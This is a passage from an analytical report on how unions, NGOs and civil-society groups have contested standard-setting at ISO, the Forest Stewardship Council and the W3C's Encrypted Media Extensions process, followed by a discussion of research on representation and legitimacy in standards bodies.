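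The objectors may have influenced the wording. According to the scope section of a draft posted by BSI, the standard does not replace collective bargaining or codetermination, the legal right of workers in some countries to share in company decisions. This clause protects bargaining where the law already does, but a company in a country without strong unions could still show customers a certificate for good staff management, even though no worker representative had helped define what that meant.

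The block on the social responsibility committee lasted longer, but ISO continued by another route, setting up an ESG advisory group in June 2021 that Canada, Britain and Brazil were to lead. Three years later, their national bodies organised workshops to write a framework for ESG principles, according to ANSI's *Framework for Implementing Environmental, Social, and Governance Principles* (2024). The framework became a workshop agreement, the type of document ETUC had opposed for humane entrepreneurship.

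In July 2026 the national bodies of Brazil, France, Denmark, India and Britain proposed a committee that would turn that agreement into a full standard. ISO's *Responsible Business Practices and Sustainability Reporting* (2026), the proposal form, also provides for a subcommittee on social responsibility, with AFNOR as its secretariat, and for a revision of ISO 26000 if members approve one. One reason the proposers give is that ISO 26000 "lacks normative components for measurement, voluntary certification, and comparability". Unions and employers had both wanted the guide to exclude certification. The proposers add that any change would take account of the guide's existing position. They list the ILO as a partner this time, but again no union or employers' organisation.

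Voting closed on 1 October 2026. If the members voted to approve, the committee that the board refused in 2021 will be set up as part of a larger one. ISO 26000 still has its 2010 wording, which is the objectors' longest-lasting success.

The new committee would also take over ISO's work on the UN Sustainable Development Goals, seventeen targets for 2030 that include decent work. ISO published guidelines on them in 2024 and is drafting a management system standard with requirements, ISO 53001, jointly with the UN Development Programme (UNDP). The partnership weakens the unions' position. UNDP can serve as what Wood calls a booster for ISO, so ISO does not always need the ILO's support. Governments run UNDP without the workers' delegates who give unions influence over the ILO.

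Proposals come back every few years, and unions have few people to watch for them. When ETUC evaluated its standards project in 2020, only 24 of the 50 unions on its standards committee were active in the work. In *Democracy must set the standard* (Social Europe, 2024), which ETUC sponsored, ETUC's deputy general secretary Claes-Mikael Ståhl objected to ISO's plans for standards on AI and surveillance at work. He wanted to end standards bodies' free rein over subjects that affect fundamental rights.

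ETUC does not try to stop every social standard. It worked from the beginning on ISO 37002, guidelines for handling reports from whistleblowers, and says the 2021 text includes almost all its demands. A worker who discovers wrongdoing can consult a union representative, who may then report it in the worker's place, and the guidelines protect both.

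## Forests: NGOs with a certification scheme of their own

Groups that block an ISO proposal may have to block it again a few years later. In the early 1990s, environmental groups concerned about logging instead joined timber traders and retailers to found the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which sets its own rules for managing forests and lets companies put its label on wood from forests that follow them. They didn't need ISO's permission or the backing of an intergovernmental body such as the ILO. *Stakeholders' Influence and Contribution to Social Standards Development* (Balzarova and Castka, 2012) contrasts FSC, a new organisation with a certifiable standard for one industry, with ISO 26000, which an existing organisation wrote as guidance for everyone.

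### Why the campaigners stopped waiting for governments

In 1987 Friends of the Earth in Britain published the *Good Wood Guide*, which sorted hundreds of timber dealers and shops mainly by whether they sold tropical wood. Companies in the best category could use a seal of approval. The guide listed most companies, including Harrods and the home improvement chain B&Q, as contributing to rainforest destruction. But many companies with the seal had simply avoided tropical timber, and the campaigners had no criteria for judging whether the temperate forests that supplied them were any better. Friends of the Earth dropped the seal in 1990.

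This history comes from *Some notes on the early years of FSC* (Synnott 2005). Timothy Synnott, a forester, drafted several versions of FSC's standards and became its first executive director. He is a committed supporter of certification, but he draws on minutes, drafts and letters from the time, including hostile ones.

Friends of the Earth also tried to work through governments. In 1989 it persuaded the British government to propose a study to the International Tropical Timber Organization (ITTO), whose member states either produce or import tropical timber. The study would examine how to inspect forests and label the wood from well-managed ones. Malaysia strongly opposed it, with support from Indonesia and Cameroon, and Britain deleted certification and labelling from the stated objectives. The ITTO then discussed several more studies without deciding anything. Unlike the unions at the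 ILO, the campaigners had no votes there, and the governments of timber exporters could stall a plan that threatened their trade.

The campaigners then decided to set up their own certification scheme. Hubert Kwisthout, a timber trader, had proposed an independent agency to monitor forests, and in April 1991 WWF's British branch and B&Q gave him money to develop the idea. That month 17 people met in San Francisco to discuss a charter. A year later 43 people from ten countries met in Washington and elected an interim board. Supporters then held consultations in eleven countries, and in October 1993 the board convened a founding assembly in Toronto.

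The assembly nearly broke up. Many of the NGOs objected to giving a vote to anyone with a commercial interest in timber, including B&Q. A German group, Rettet den Regenwald, warned that the scheme might give the timber industry a "green veneer". The opposition shrank during the meeting, partly because Indigenous representatives from Brazil and Papua New Guinea did not share the opponents' objection to all logging in tropical forests. In the end a small group abstained.

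### How the chambers share the votes

The interim board came to Toronto proposing a foundation without members. Its legal adviser had warned that frequent assemblies would be expensive and that an open membership would threaten the balance of interests. The participants would not accept an organisation in which they had no further say, so the board changed its mind, and a large majority voted for a membership association.

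To stop any one interest from taking over, the founders divided the members into chambers and gave each chamber a fixed share of the vote. The economic chamber had 25 per cent, and a joint chamber of social and environmental groups had 75 per cent. Each chamber had a northern part for richer countries and a southern part for poorer ones. Leaving aside that division, if 300 companies and 100 NGOs and unions had voted, one NGO's vote would have counted as much as nine companies' votes. If another 300 companies had joined, the economic chamber would still have had a quarter of the vote.

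FSC later equalized the voting weights, so its environmental, social and economic chambers now have a third of the votes each. Companies therefore cannot outvote either of the other two chambers by having more members, a protection that unions and NGOs lack at ISO.

The arrangement was hard to run, and FSC's first general assembly, in 1996, almost collapsed. Staff of the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand, who were designing a similar scheme for fish, the Marine Stewardship Council, attended as observers and recommended that the new scheme have no members. Synnott nevertheless thinks FSC would have achieved much less as a foundation, because its members' support gave it a credibility that no other forestry scheme had.

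Unions were divided over FSC. In 1993, after comments from the international federation of building and wood workers, the drafters required forest managers to comply with specific ILO conventions, which helped win over unions in several countries. But FSC took several years to produce a checklist of what compliance involved. The Canadian woodworkers' union, IWA Canada, refused to support the scheme. In the union newspaper article *ISO standards should help secure markets*, Pollock (1996) complained that one of FSC's certifiers asked for little more than wages at or above the local standard and an accident rate that was not unusually high. The union also resented FSC's environmental members for organising boycotts of Canadian wood.

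### How retailers created the demand

FSC leaves forest inspections to certification firms it approves, which check forests against its principles and against national standards based on them. For a wooden shelf to carry the label, the sawmill, the board maker and the furniture factory must also each keep certified wood traceable and have an auditor confirm it, a requirement known as chain of custody.

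Forest owners had little reason to pay for certification until retailers asked for it. B&Q adopted a policy in September 1991 of buying from well-managed forests and using certification as proof. In February 1992 WWF brought together a group of British companies that promised to phase out wood from other sources by the end of 1995. The supermarket chain Sainsbury's and the home improvement chain Homebase were among the early members. FSC did not sign contracts with its first four certification firms until February 1996, so the retailers had committed to buying certified wood before it was available.

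Synnott visited B&Q's suppliers in early 1992 and found that some could not trace their wood even to its country of origin. The suppliers were willing to check their sources but reluctant to spend much for one customer. Their attitude changed as more retailers asked the same questions. Similar buyers' groups appeared in other European countries, some of them under Friends of the Earth or Greenpeace.

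Synnott thinks patient negotiation persuaded the companies and that explicit threats of a boycott usually set the talks back. He is probably right about the meetings, but the companies attended because campaigners had already embarrassed them in public. He also believes the founders all wanted an alternative to boycotts, which gave loggers no reason to improve. *Forest certification* (Elliott, 2000) explains the speed of the change by contrasting a "fast track" of private policy with the slower track of government policy. A retailer can change its purchasing rules in months, whereas changing forest policy can take decades.

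Retail demand also changed some governments' positions. In 1992 Malaysia's minister for primary industries called FSC undemocratic, dishonest and impractical. Seven years later he told Synnott that he welcomed cooperation. People in Malaysia told Synnott that timber companies had asked the minister for FSC certificates to help their exports.

Governments did contribute some money, though they had not intended to. Austria had planned to restrict imports of tropical timber without a sustainability label and to raise the tariff, but it backed down after Indonesia and Malaysia protested under world trade rules. WWF persuaded the Austrian government to give part of the unspent budget to FSC, which used it to open an office in Mexico in 1994.

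### Canada and Australia bring forestry to ISO

Many timber companies disliked FSC because it was outside ISO, where they were used to taking part. The Canadian pulp and paper industry had asked the Canadian Standards Association (CSA) to write a standard for sustainable forest management. The CSA also ran ISO's environmental management committee, TC 207, and hoped the committee would endorse the CSA's work as the basis for international certification, according to *International Organization for Standardization*, a summary by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO).

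In May 1995 Canada and Australia jointly proposed that TC 207 write a guide to applying ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, to sustainable forest management. Lapointe (1995) made the case for the guide in *Sustainable Forest Management Certification*, on behalf of the Canadian Pulp and Paper Association. He expected the committee to debate at its June meeting in Oslo whether it should write guidelines for single industries at all.

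As with ISO 45001, auditors check the management system more than the results. The company chooses its own environmental targets, so two companies could hold the same certificate even if one clears whole hillsides and the other cuts single trees. A forestry version might have let both advertise sustainable management, and FSC would have had a competitor with a much better-known name.

ISO never published that guide. In June 1996, at a meeting in Rio de Janeiro, TC 207 set up a working group for what Pollock called a "bridging document". The group produced a technical report, *Information to assist forestry organizations in the use of Environmental Management System standards* (1998). A 1996 TC 207 resolution barred the report from specifying performance levels for forestry, creating a product label or supporting claims about performance. The report contains no requirements. It explains how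 a forestry company can use ISO 14001 alongside principles that others have written, including FSC's. ISO has since withdrawn the report.

The report quotes the limits without naming the committee members who insisted on them. Environmental groups had an interest in such limits. ECOLOGIA's *Joint NGO/TC207 Discussion Paper* describes many NGOs as waging "rearguard" campaigns to stop people from presenting the ISO 14000 standards as something they were not suited to be. But committee members who had nothing against a forestry label could also have wanted the limits, because a version of ISO 14001 for each industry would have broken up a standard meant for all of them. The introduction lists the integrity of the general standard among the report's aims. The NGOs got the result they needed, but how much they contributed to it is uncertain.

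The limits did not keep ISO out of forestry, since companies could be certified to ISO 14001 itself. In June 1999 a subcommittee of the Senate of Canada (1999) listed ISO, CSA and FSC as the three certification standards under discussion in the country.

### ISO's standard on tracing wood

ISO's next attempt concerned the chain of custody. By then FSC had a large rival, the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), and many companies paid for audits under both schemes. In 2013 the national standards bodies of Brazil and Germany proposed a single ISO standard, partly to reduce that expense. The trade magazine TTJ (2013) reported that most of those at a meeting of British timber companies liked the idea.

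FSC and PEFC, which had never acted together before, issued a joint statement of "sustained opposition", the phrase in ISO's own definition of consensus. FSC also denied the proposers' claim that neither scheme objected. It published a longer paper for the national bodies, in which FSC made several arguments:

- The proposers wrote that they wanted only to trace wood, but they also promised to protect Indigenous rights, workers' safety and local jobs. In the proposal form (ISO, 2013), they distinguished their project from TC 207's work by its economic and social aspects. A committee with that brief could move on to forest management.
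- If ISO set its own conditions for the wood that enters the chain, companies might be able to use material that both existing schemes rejected.
- The two schemes already covered nearly the whole market, so a third set of rules would add audits for companies, not remove them.
- ISO's work is mainly driven by industry, whereas FSC needs the agreement of social and environmental groups.

FSC was also defending its own position. The paper warns that FSC might lose "ownership" of its standards. Companies that paid for two similar audits had a fair complaint, and FSC's only answer was that one auditor could do both at once.

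ISO's members went ahead, and in October 2018 it published *Chain of custody of wood and wood-based products* (2018), known as ISO 38200. The standard's scope excludes forest management, the area that had worried FSC most, but it does set minimum requirements for the material that enters the chain, as FSC had feared. FSC now has category A liaison status with the ISO committee responsible for the standard.

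The committee is still expanding its work. In October 2026 it was about to publish an amendment for organisations with several sites. BSI also lists a comparison of ISO 38200 with the EU's law against imports linked to deforestation, and a June 2025 proposal on biodiversity in managed forests. Forest biodiversity is much closer to FSC's core work than tracing wood is.

### The price of success: a rival label

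FSC's voting rules satisfied NGOs but put off many forest owners, especially small ones in Europe, who objected that environmental groups and developing countries had more say than the industry. Industry groups began work on a competing scheme in 1998, according to *Forest certification*, an article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth. The scheme started as Pan-European Forest Certification and later became the worldwide PEFC.

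FSC's thirtieth-anniversary page puts its certified area at over 150 million hectares. In 2013 FSC and PEFC together accounted for 98 per cent of the world's certified forests, according to the trade magazine WBPI. The NGOs therefore made certification a normal part of the timber trade, but much of the certified wood comes from forests whose owners chose PEFC, which the NGOs did not design.

A rival label might lower requirements, because forest owners can pick the easier scheme, or raise them, because the weaker scheme has to catch up to be credible. The clearest case of FSC relaxing a rule came before PEFC existed. At first, every product with the FSC label had to consist entirely of certified wood. In 1995, a Scottish manufacturer of wood-based board told Synnott that his material came from thousands of properties, most of which would not have certificates for years. Pollock had predicted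 that the policy would fail for such products.

In 1997 FSC relaxed its rules. A product could now contain up to 75 per cent recycled material, and up to 30 per cent of the remaining new wood could come from uncertified forests. In a board with 75 per cent recycled material, certified wood might therefore make up only 17.5 per cent of the total. Some members thought this would ruin the label. Synnott defends the change as setting a target that hundreds of companies could reach, and he notes that other schemes copied it. The pressure came from manufacturers who could have stayed out of the scheme altogether, and it would have existed even if FSC had had no competitor.

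There are also signs of movement in the other direction. FSC's members decided to bar companies that violate core ILO conventions or lack a health and safety policy from using its brand, and by FSC's account PEFC added requirements for the same purpose. FSC wrote this in 2013, when it was allied with PEFC and had no reason to play down the similarity. In Britain, forest owners who had rejected certification began negotiating with environmental groups after certified wood from Poland, Sweden and Malaysia reached the market, and the two sides agreed on a common national standard. The state forestry enterprise received FSC's label in January 2000. These cases concern chains of custody and one country, and they don't show whether PEFC's forests are as well managed as FSC's.

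### What made the strategy possible

The NGOs could put pressure on loggers in Borneo because the wood ended up in shops with well-known names. Synnott noticed that certification gained a high profile early in countries that import much of their timber, such as Britain and the Netherlands, and in big exporters such as Sweden. It took longer in France, Germany and the United States, which supply more of their own. Such campaigns have much less leverage when the buyer is another company that the public has never heard of.

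An auditor also has to be able to check the claim. In a forest, inspectors can compare the cut area with the management plan and look for damage to streams and soil. A certified plank looks like any other, but auditors can compare a mill's purchases with its sales. If the mill buys 100 tonnes of certified logs and sells 150 tonnes of certified boards, something is wrong.

Even in forestry, the labour rules were harder to audit. Inspectors can examine stumps long after the trees are cut, but workers who have been warned not to complain may not tell them about poor conditions. In 1996, the certifier that Pollock criticised kept its audit reports and its information on working conditions confidential, so a union could not find out what the inspectors had seen.

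## Encrypted Media Extensions: a web standard adopted over NGO objections

NGOs at the FSC had a guaranteed share of the votes because they had helped to found it. At the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes technical standards for the web, NGOs can join and vote on the same terms as companies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American NGO that defends civil liberties online, joined in 2013. Over the next four years it objected to a standard for playing copy-protected video and appealed, which forced a vote of the members, but it lost.

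### How the W3C is organised

Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, founded the W3C in 1994. By March 2016 it had 412 members, including companies, universities, governments and non-profit organisations (Mercier, 2016, *Information about W3C and Encrypted Media Extensions (EME)*, a factsheet for journalists). Organisations join directly, whereas at ISO an NGO would have to go through a national mirror committee. Under W3C's rules, each member has one representative on the Advisory Committee, which reviews proposed standards (W3C, 2020).

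Fees depend on a member's revenue, type and country. As of April 2026, W3C's *Membership Fees* lists annual fees of $7,900 for an American non-profit and €59,500 for a large French company. An NGO therefore pays much less than a large company for the same vote.

Working groups write the standards, and each group has a charter that sets its scope. A member that disagrees with a charter or a finished text can file a formal objection. At the time of this dispute, Berners-Lee, as the W3C's Director, judged whether there was consensus and decided whether to overrule objections. Members could appeal against his decision, and the W3C held a vote if more than 5 per cent of members supported the appeal. Browser makers are free to ignore a finished standard, which the W3C calls a Recommendation.

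### What the standard does

Film companies usually insist on digital rights management (DRM), software that limits what viewers can do with a video. Viewers once had to install a plug-in such as Adobe Flash or Microsoft Silverlight to watch protected films in a browser. In February 2012 several W3C members proposed Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) to replace these plug-ins. EME's main editors worked or had worked for Google, Microsoft and Netflix, according to Streaming Media's *W3C Announces Publication of EME as a Recommendation or Web Standard*.

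When someone opens a protected film, the web page uses EME to check which DRM system the browser supports. The browser then starts a content decryption module, which is separate software that usually comes from a DRM company and whose code is secret. The module generates a request for a key, and the web page passes it to a licence server and returns the response. The module can then unlock the film.

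The W3C standardised the interface but not the decryption module. It required only a simple system called Clear Key, which needs no DRM, and therefore maintained that EME was not a DRM standard. EFF replied that nobody would be working on EME if it were not useful for DRM.

### Why EFF wanted a promise not to sue

EFF's main concern was the law that protects DRM. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing an access control, in many cases even for a lawful purpose. The European Union and Canada have similar laws. A researcher who bypasses a decryption module to look for security flaws might face a lawsuit even if they copied no films.

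Evidence from other products suggested that this risk discourages research. EFF cited Jay Radcliffe, a security consultant with type 1 diabetes, who told the US Copyright Office that he had not tested certain insulin pumps because his lawyer advised against it. The Office had granted security researchers an exemption in 2015, but it lasted only two years, applied only in the United States and did not cover sharing the tools that other researchers would need to check a result.

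Developers who adapt videos for disabled people faced a similar problem. Software could scan Netflix's whole catalogue for flashing lights that might trigger epileptic seizures, but it would have to bypass EME. The W3C answered that its tests had found no barriers to captions, transcripts or audio description, which did not address automated scanning. EME allows warnings about flashing lights, but somebody first has to produce them, and EFF argued that there were far too many videos to do this by hand.

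EFF proposed a covenant, a binding promise by everyone in the working group, modeled on the W3C's patent policy. Under that policy, participants promise not to use their patents to sue people who implement the group's work. Boing Boing's *Will the W3C strike a bargain to save the Web from DRM?* (2016) explains that the policy had let the W3C protect developers without taking a side on whether software patents are good.

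Under the covenant, participants would irrevocably give up lawsuits under circumvention law over three kinds of act:

- bypassing any implementation of the standard;
- publishing an implementation that does not comply with it;
- disclosing a security flaw in the standard or an implementation.

Companies could still have sued anyone who infringed their copyright. But the first item applied whatever the purpose of the bypass, so a studio could no longer have used circumvention law even against someone who broke the protection to pirate films. EFF later described a narrower version that allowed a circumvention claim if the company also had another legal ground for suing. EFF acknowledged that the covenant was incomplete because it would not have bound companies outside the W3C.

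### Objections from 2013 to 2016

EFF filed its first objection as soon as it became a full W3C member, The Register reported in *EFF files objections with W3C decrying addition of DRM to HTML5* (2013). It wanted the W3C not to work on DRM. That September, Berners-Lee overruled EFF and allowed the W3C to work on protected video. In a blog post the following month, he asked what web developers could demand in return for considering something that might be "very onerous".

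EFF's covenant was an answer to that question, but it came two years later, when the working group's charter was up for renewal in late 2015. By then most major browsers already supported EME.

EFF and the W3C disagree about what happened next. According to EFF, enough members supported its change to prevent the renewal, and 90 days of talks made significant progress before the W3C's leaders ended them. The W3C replied that a task force had spent several months on the proposal and that a "large majority" of members did not want the covenant, as written or slightly modified. The discussions were confidential, so outsiders cannot check either account.

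According to an email from EFF's representative, Doctorow (2016), Berners-Lee could make the covenant a condition for renewing the charter, make it a condition for publishing the standard, or let the group continue without one. He chose the third. Doctorow then asked the working group to discuss a covenant before it finished its text, but the group's chair, Paul Cotton of Microsoft, refused because the subject was outside the charter. The objectors could not get the covenant into the charter either, because the members had not reached consensus.

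### The Director's decision and the members' vote

Opposition continued into 2017. Le Hégaret (2017), a W3C manager, counted "23 or so objections" to a further extension of the charter. When the W3C asked members in March to review the finished text, the Ethereum Foundation (2017), which supports a blockchain network, objected that EME was inconsistent with the W3C's principles. The Free Software Foundation's *Tim Berners-Lee approves Web DRM* (2017) mentions outside support for the objectors from a UN official, human rights defenders and well-known security researchers.

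Berners-Lee approved the standard on 6 July 2017. W3C's *Disposition of Comments for Encrypted Media Extensions and Director's decision* sorts the objections into seven groups and answers each one.

| Objection | Berners-Lee's answer |
|---|---|
| Too little protection for users | He had the editors set out the rules for decryption modules more clearly, but the standard cannot fully enforce them |
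| Hard to support in free software | Free software can implement EME, and no browser has to |
| No definition of the decryption module | Overruled for the first version, but open for a later one |
| No covenant | Overruled: a minority of members should not block work the group was chartered to do |
| Barriers for disabled people | EME is better than the alternatives |
| Barriers for new companies | Browser makers outside the group had managed to support EME |
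| Films lost to archives | He agreed with the concern but considered it a matter for copyright law |

EFF appealed in July 2017, asking the W3C to poll members on whether to negotiate a covenant before publishing EME. More than 5 per cent of members supported an appeal, but the vote announced in Mercier (2017) was on whether to approve or reject the W3C's decision to publish. Members that liked the standard but wanted a covenant therefore had to vote against the standard or give up the covenant.

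The vote ended in mid-September, with 108 members supporting the decision, 57 opposing it and 20 abstaining, according to W3C (2017). Fewer than half of the W3C's more than 400 members took part. Excluding abstentions, 35 per cent voted against. A draft with that result would have failed at ISO, which allows no more than a quarter of votes against. The comparison is rough, since ISO counts countries, but it shows how large a minority the W3C overruled.

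The W3C published the standard on 18 September 2017, and EFF resigned the same day. Techdirt's *EFF Resigns From W3C After DRM In HTML Is Approved* (2017) called the vote secret. The W3C's announcement gives only the totals, so it does not show how many of the 57 opponents were companies. EFF wrote in its resignation letter that many members' representatives had privately called EME a terrible idea while their employers supported it. Nobody can verify that claim, but it is plausible in a body where engineers vote on their employers' behalf.

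### Why the W3C went ahead

In W3C's *On EME in HTML5* (2017), Berners-Lee had argued that if the W3C refused to recommend EME, browser makers would develop it elsewhere. He compared himself to King Canute, who could not hold back the tide. Film companies could also move their customers to apps or set-top boxes, where they can learn much more about what people watch. A browser can at least confine the decryption module in a sandbox, which limits its access to the rest of the computer.

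His prediction was well founded, because companies had put EME into their browsers before the W3C approved it. Mark Watson of Netflix also credited the W3C with safeguards he thought EME would probably have lacked otherwise, including limits on the decryption module's access to the network. *Reflections on the EME debate*, by the W3C's chief executive, Jeff Jaffe, credits the critics with improving security, privacy and accessibility.

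The W3C could not stop EME, but it could have withheld its approval. EFF argued that by adopting the project, the W3C had given it staff, protection from patent claims and "moral authority". If companies valued these things, the W3C could have asked for the covenant in exchange. Berners-Lee thought the W3C had too little leverage to do this, and added that the companies in the working group were not the ones most likely to sue. EFF disputed this second point, since courts let DRM makers sue more easily than film owners can. The W3C never found out whether the companies would have accepted a covenant in exchange for its approval.

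Berners-Lee's post does not mention any company threatening to leave, and none needed to, because everyone involved knew that the companies could work on video without the W3C. The W3C depends on browser makers to implement its standards, so if Google, Microsoft and Apple had taken their work elsewhere, it would have had little influence over how people watch films online. EFF's departure changed nothing in any browser. The companies' control of the browsers is enough to explain the decision, although readers who commented on the post accused the W3C of protecting its income from corporate members.

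EFF had a vote, legal and technical expertise and public support, but it could not penalise the W3C for refusing. It could not use the triadic strategy either, because the W3C did not need any outside organisation's approval. The UN official who supported the objectors had no formal role, unlike the ILO in the work on ISO 26000. Existing law also favoured the companies. It already gave them the right to sue, so they lost nothing when the talks on a covenant failed.

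A covenant might have had a better chance in 2013, when the W3C had not yet agreed to work on EME and fewer browsers supported it. But at that time EFF was asking the W3C to reject the project altogether, and accepting a covenant would have meant conceding that DRM had a place in web standards.

### What the W3C changed afterwards

In 2023, W3C's members approved rules that moved decisions on formal objections from the Director to a council made up of the chief executive and two mostly elected bodies, the Advisory Board and the Technical Architecture Group (W3C, 2023). They did so because Berners-Lee was gradually withdrawing, not because of the dispute over EME. In notes on the change, W3C (2023) explains that the staff could not take over his role because they lacked his legitimacy, and that formal objections "are rarely only technical".

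Objectors now have a clearer procedure. The W3C must publish every formal objection to a public document, and the council must publish its decision with reasons. Under the W3C's guide for the council, it should also consider views that may be under-represented where the decision was made. But objectors must still make a convincing case, and the council should give due weight to a working group's consensus. Since August 2025 the process has also included a formal stage for settling disputes over a charter before members vote on it, which the W3C hopes will reduce objections (W3C, 2025).

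Under these rules, the 2016 talks about the covenant would probably have left a better public record. But the same kinds of organisation that voted on EME elect most of the council, and large companies can still develop their technology elsewhere. The changes the W3C announced in 2023 include nothing like the covenant.

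## What studies show about representation and acceptance

The W3C published its video standard although 35 per cent of the votes cast were against it, and browsers went on using it. Most of the other cases rest on the assumption that a standards body loses acceptance if it leaves out the people its standards affect, and the W3C outcome fits poorly with that. ISO endorses the same principle when it claims authority on the ground that all interested parties take part. Research on ISO supports the assumption for some subjects and audiences, but less firmly than campaigners would like.

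### How ISO justifies different kinds of standard

ISO's catalogue now runs from shipping containers to human resources. In *Legitimation Strategies of Transnational Private Institutions*, the political scientist Solveig Bjørkholt (2026) compared how ISO justifies its standards across the whole catalogue and found that the justifications vary systematically with the subject. The measures and figures below come from an earlier version of the article, included in her doctoral thesis, *The Politics of International Standardization* (Bjørkholt, 2025).

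Bjørkholt distinguishes technocratic justifications, which appeal to expertise and problem-solving, from democratic ones, which appeal to participation, accountability and the protection of rights. Earlier scholars usually linked democratic justifications to how a rule is made and technocratic ones to how well it works, but she argues that both kinds can appear at either stage. For example, ISO has called the making of ISO 26000 "the largest stakeholder consultation on social responsibility ever held", which is a democratic argument for a finished standard.

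She used the language model GPT-3.5 to sort standards into two groups. Physical standards specify products, materials or tests, such as those for footwear or paper. Societal standards cover how an organisation or system works, in areas such as management systems, IT security and tourism. She then measured each kind of justification at both stages.

| Justification | While the committee writes the standard | When ISO presents the standard |
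|---|---|---|
| Democratic | How evenly member countries are spread over five world regions, and liaison organisations over ten sectors | Words typical of UN General Assembly speeches or of writing on corporate responsibility, and sentences that make a democratic argument, in ISO's news articles |
| Technocratic | Research spending, numbers of researchers and similar figures for the countries on the committee | Words typical of research abstracts and patents, and sentences that make a technocratic argument, in the same articles |

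One of her two diversity indices is based on the chance that two members picked at random come from different regions. A committee of 20 countries scores 1, the maximum, if four come from each of the five regions, and 0.4 if 16 are European and four are Asian.

The results mostly matched her expectations. Committees with a wider spread of regions and sectors produced more societal standards, and committees whose member countries had more research capacity produced more physical ones. If a committee's regional diversity rose by half on one of the indices, her model predicted one more societal standard a year, which is a lot because committees produce few of them. ISO's news articles used about 3 per cent more of the UN vocabulary when they mentioned a societal standard. When they mentioned a physical one, the share of sentences making a technocratic argument rose by about 7 per cent. The model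 compares each committee with itself over time and removes trends common to all committees, so the pattern isn't simply due to some committees always having been more diverse.

Some of these measures are weak evidence for the pattern. An article about a standard on working conditions will contain words such as "labour" and "rights" whatever it argues, so the word counts partly reflect the topic. The sentence coding is better evidence because it records whether a sentence gives a justification. One estimate, that eleven more researchers per million inhabitants are associated with one more physical standard a year, is hard to take literally because rich countries have thousands of researchers per million.

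Committee diversity is also doubtful evidence of strategy, because ISO's central office doesn't decide which countries and liaison organisations join a committee. Countries with few researchers may simply care more about management standards, since their exporters need the certificates. The committee that scores 1 for regional diversity would get the same score even if all 20 countries had sent company engineers. Bjørkholt's evidence is therefore good on how ISO talks about its standards, but much weaker on whether workers or consumers have a say in them.

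### Colombia: accepting ISO despite doubts about its committees

Bjørkholt's study of how ISO tries to win acceptance leaves open whether representation wins it. Stepan Wood, whose triadic strategy depends on ISO's need for legitimacy, had asked people in Colombia about this. In 2008, ISO was drafting ISO 26000 and ICONTEC, Colombia's national standards body, was finishing its own guide to social responsibility. Wood interviewed 33 people that year at 24 Colombian organisations, including ministries, trade associations, a union federation, consumer and human rights groups, and an Indigenous organisation.

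Nearly all of the 24 organisations said that a standard on social responsibility needs a consensus process in which every affected group can take part effectively. Fewer than a third were confident that ISO's or ICONTEC's committee met this requirement, half thought that neither did, and the rest were unsure. They widely agreed that industry was well represented, that ISO's working group had too few people from labour and consumer groups, and that ICONTEC's committee had almost none. Yet all but one concluded that ISO, ICONTEC or both had legitimate authority to write such standards.

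The doubters justified accepting ISO in several ways. Many reasoned that the standards bodies had done their best. Some blamed the missing groups for staying away. Members of ICONTEC's committee said that unions and consumer groups had turned down invitations, but the labour, consumer and human rights organisations that Wood interviewed said nobody had invited them. Others cited reasons such as ISO's worldwide recognition and the number of companies already using its standards. One academic considered participation "totally important" but added, "No companies ask who participated in standards development."

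Wood attributes the result to the communities these people belonged to. Almost four-fifths of the organisations were part of what Wood calls the standardisation community, meaning that they sat on committees, used ISO standards, or advised and audited companies that did. The people most satisfied with the committees were also the most involved in standards work. Four of the five organisations outside that community belonged to a second one, whose members promote corporate social responsibility and think that voluntary action by companies can do some good. Members of both communities had learned to see several grounds for ISO's authority, so they could still accept it when ISO failed on one of them.

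Colombia's history made the second community unusually large. Since the 1950s employers had funded non-profit bodies called *cajas de compensación*, which by 2008 used a 4 per cent payroll tax to provide health care, housing, credit and other services. The *cajas* had started ICONTEC's work on the guide and chaired its committee. A voluntary standard written mainly by business seemed less strange in Colombia than it might in a country where people expect the state to provide such services.

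The Indigenous organisation belonged to neither community and rejected voluntary standards altogether. Its representative said companies in Colombia did not even comply with mandatory rules and that voluntary standards "can be used as a shield" against enforcement.

Wood concludes that standards bodies might gain little legitimacy by spending much more on inclusion, but the study gives this conclusion limited support. Wood chose organisations that were already active on social responsibility, which left out most of the people likely to reject the idea. The explanation is also nearly circular, because Wood counted the union federation and the consumer group as marginal members of the second community for accepting voluntary initiatives, which is close to the attitude that membership is supposed to explain. One dissenter among 24 is too few to test the explanation. ISO 26000, with its six stakeholder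 categories, was also an easy case for ISO.

Even so, the interviews are evidence against the simplest version of the assumption, because they show that people can sincerely believe fair representation is essential, see that it is missing, and still accept the standards body.

### A Swiss project that helped associations to take part

Representation may affect what a standard contains, even if it matters less to acceptance than people claim. Researchers at the University of Lausanne tested this between 2010 and 2014 in a university-funded project called INTERNORM. *Translating Technical Diplomacy* (Graz and Hauert, 2019) describes the design. Many scholars believe that civil society is absent from standards committees because it lacks expertise, time and money. The researchers supplied some of each, joined the Swiss standards body on behalf of a group of associations, and observed the results.

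*Civil society organisations participating in ISO TC 228 and ISO TC 229*, by Hauert, Audétat and colleagues, describes a project at its halfway point. The project invited about twenty associations, which had to be non-profit membership organisations with no commercial interests and a head office in Switzerland. The partners were the largest Swiss consumers' association, three environmental groups, two unions and an association for people with disabilities. Only one of the partners had worked on standards before.

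Most of the associations that declined could not see what ISO had to do with their work. Some were active only locally, and a patients' organisation that mostly advised its own members did not see how standards would fit in. One that had refused later joined because a member happened to deal with standards in another job. Help with costs alone could not overcome such doubts. ISO had 214 technical committees and more than 3,880 projects in 2010, so the researchers first had to find topics the associations were already campaigning on. They offered four, and the partners chose nanotechnology and tourism. The unions were interested in nanotechnology because of safety in the chemical industry, and the consumer groups wanted labels on products that contain nanomaterials.

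Taking part required a lot of work, even with a university's support. In two years the researchers received more than 900 emails about the two committees, over half with attachments. They condensed these into one-page factsheets and brought in specialists, including a toxicologist, to work out with the associations what a draft would mean in practice. The Swiss standards body cut its fees and treated the group as a single member. By the end, INTERNORM had joined 11 expert groups, spent more than 45 days in ISO meetings and submitted over 150 comments.

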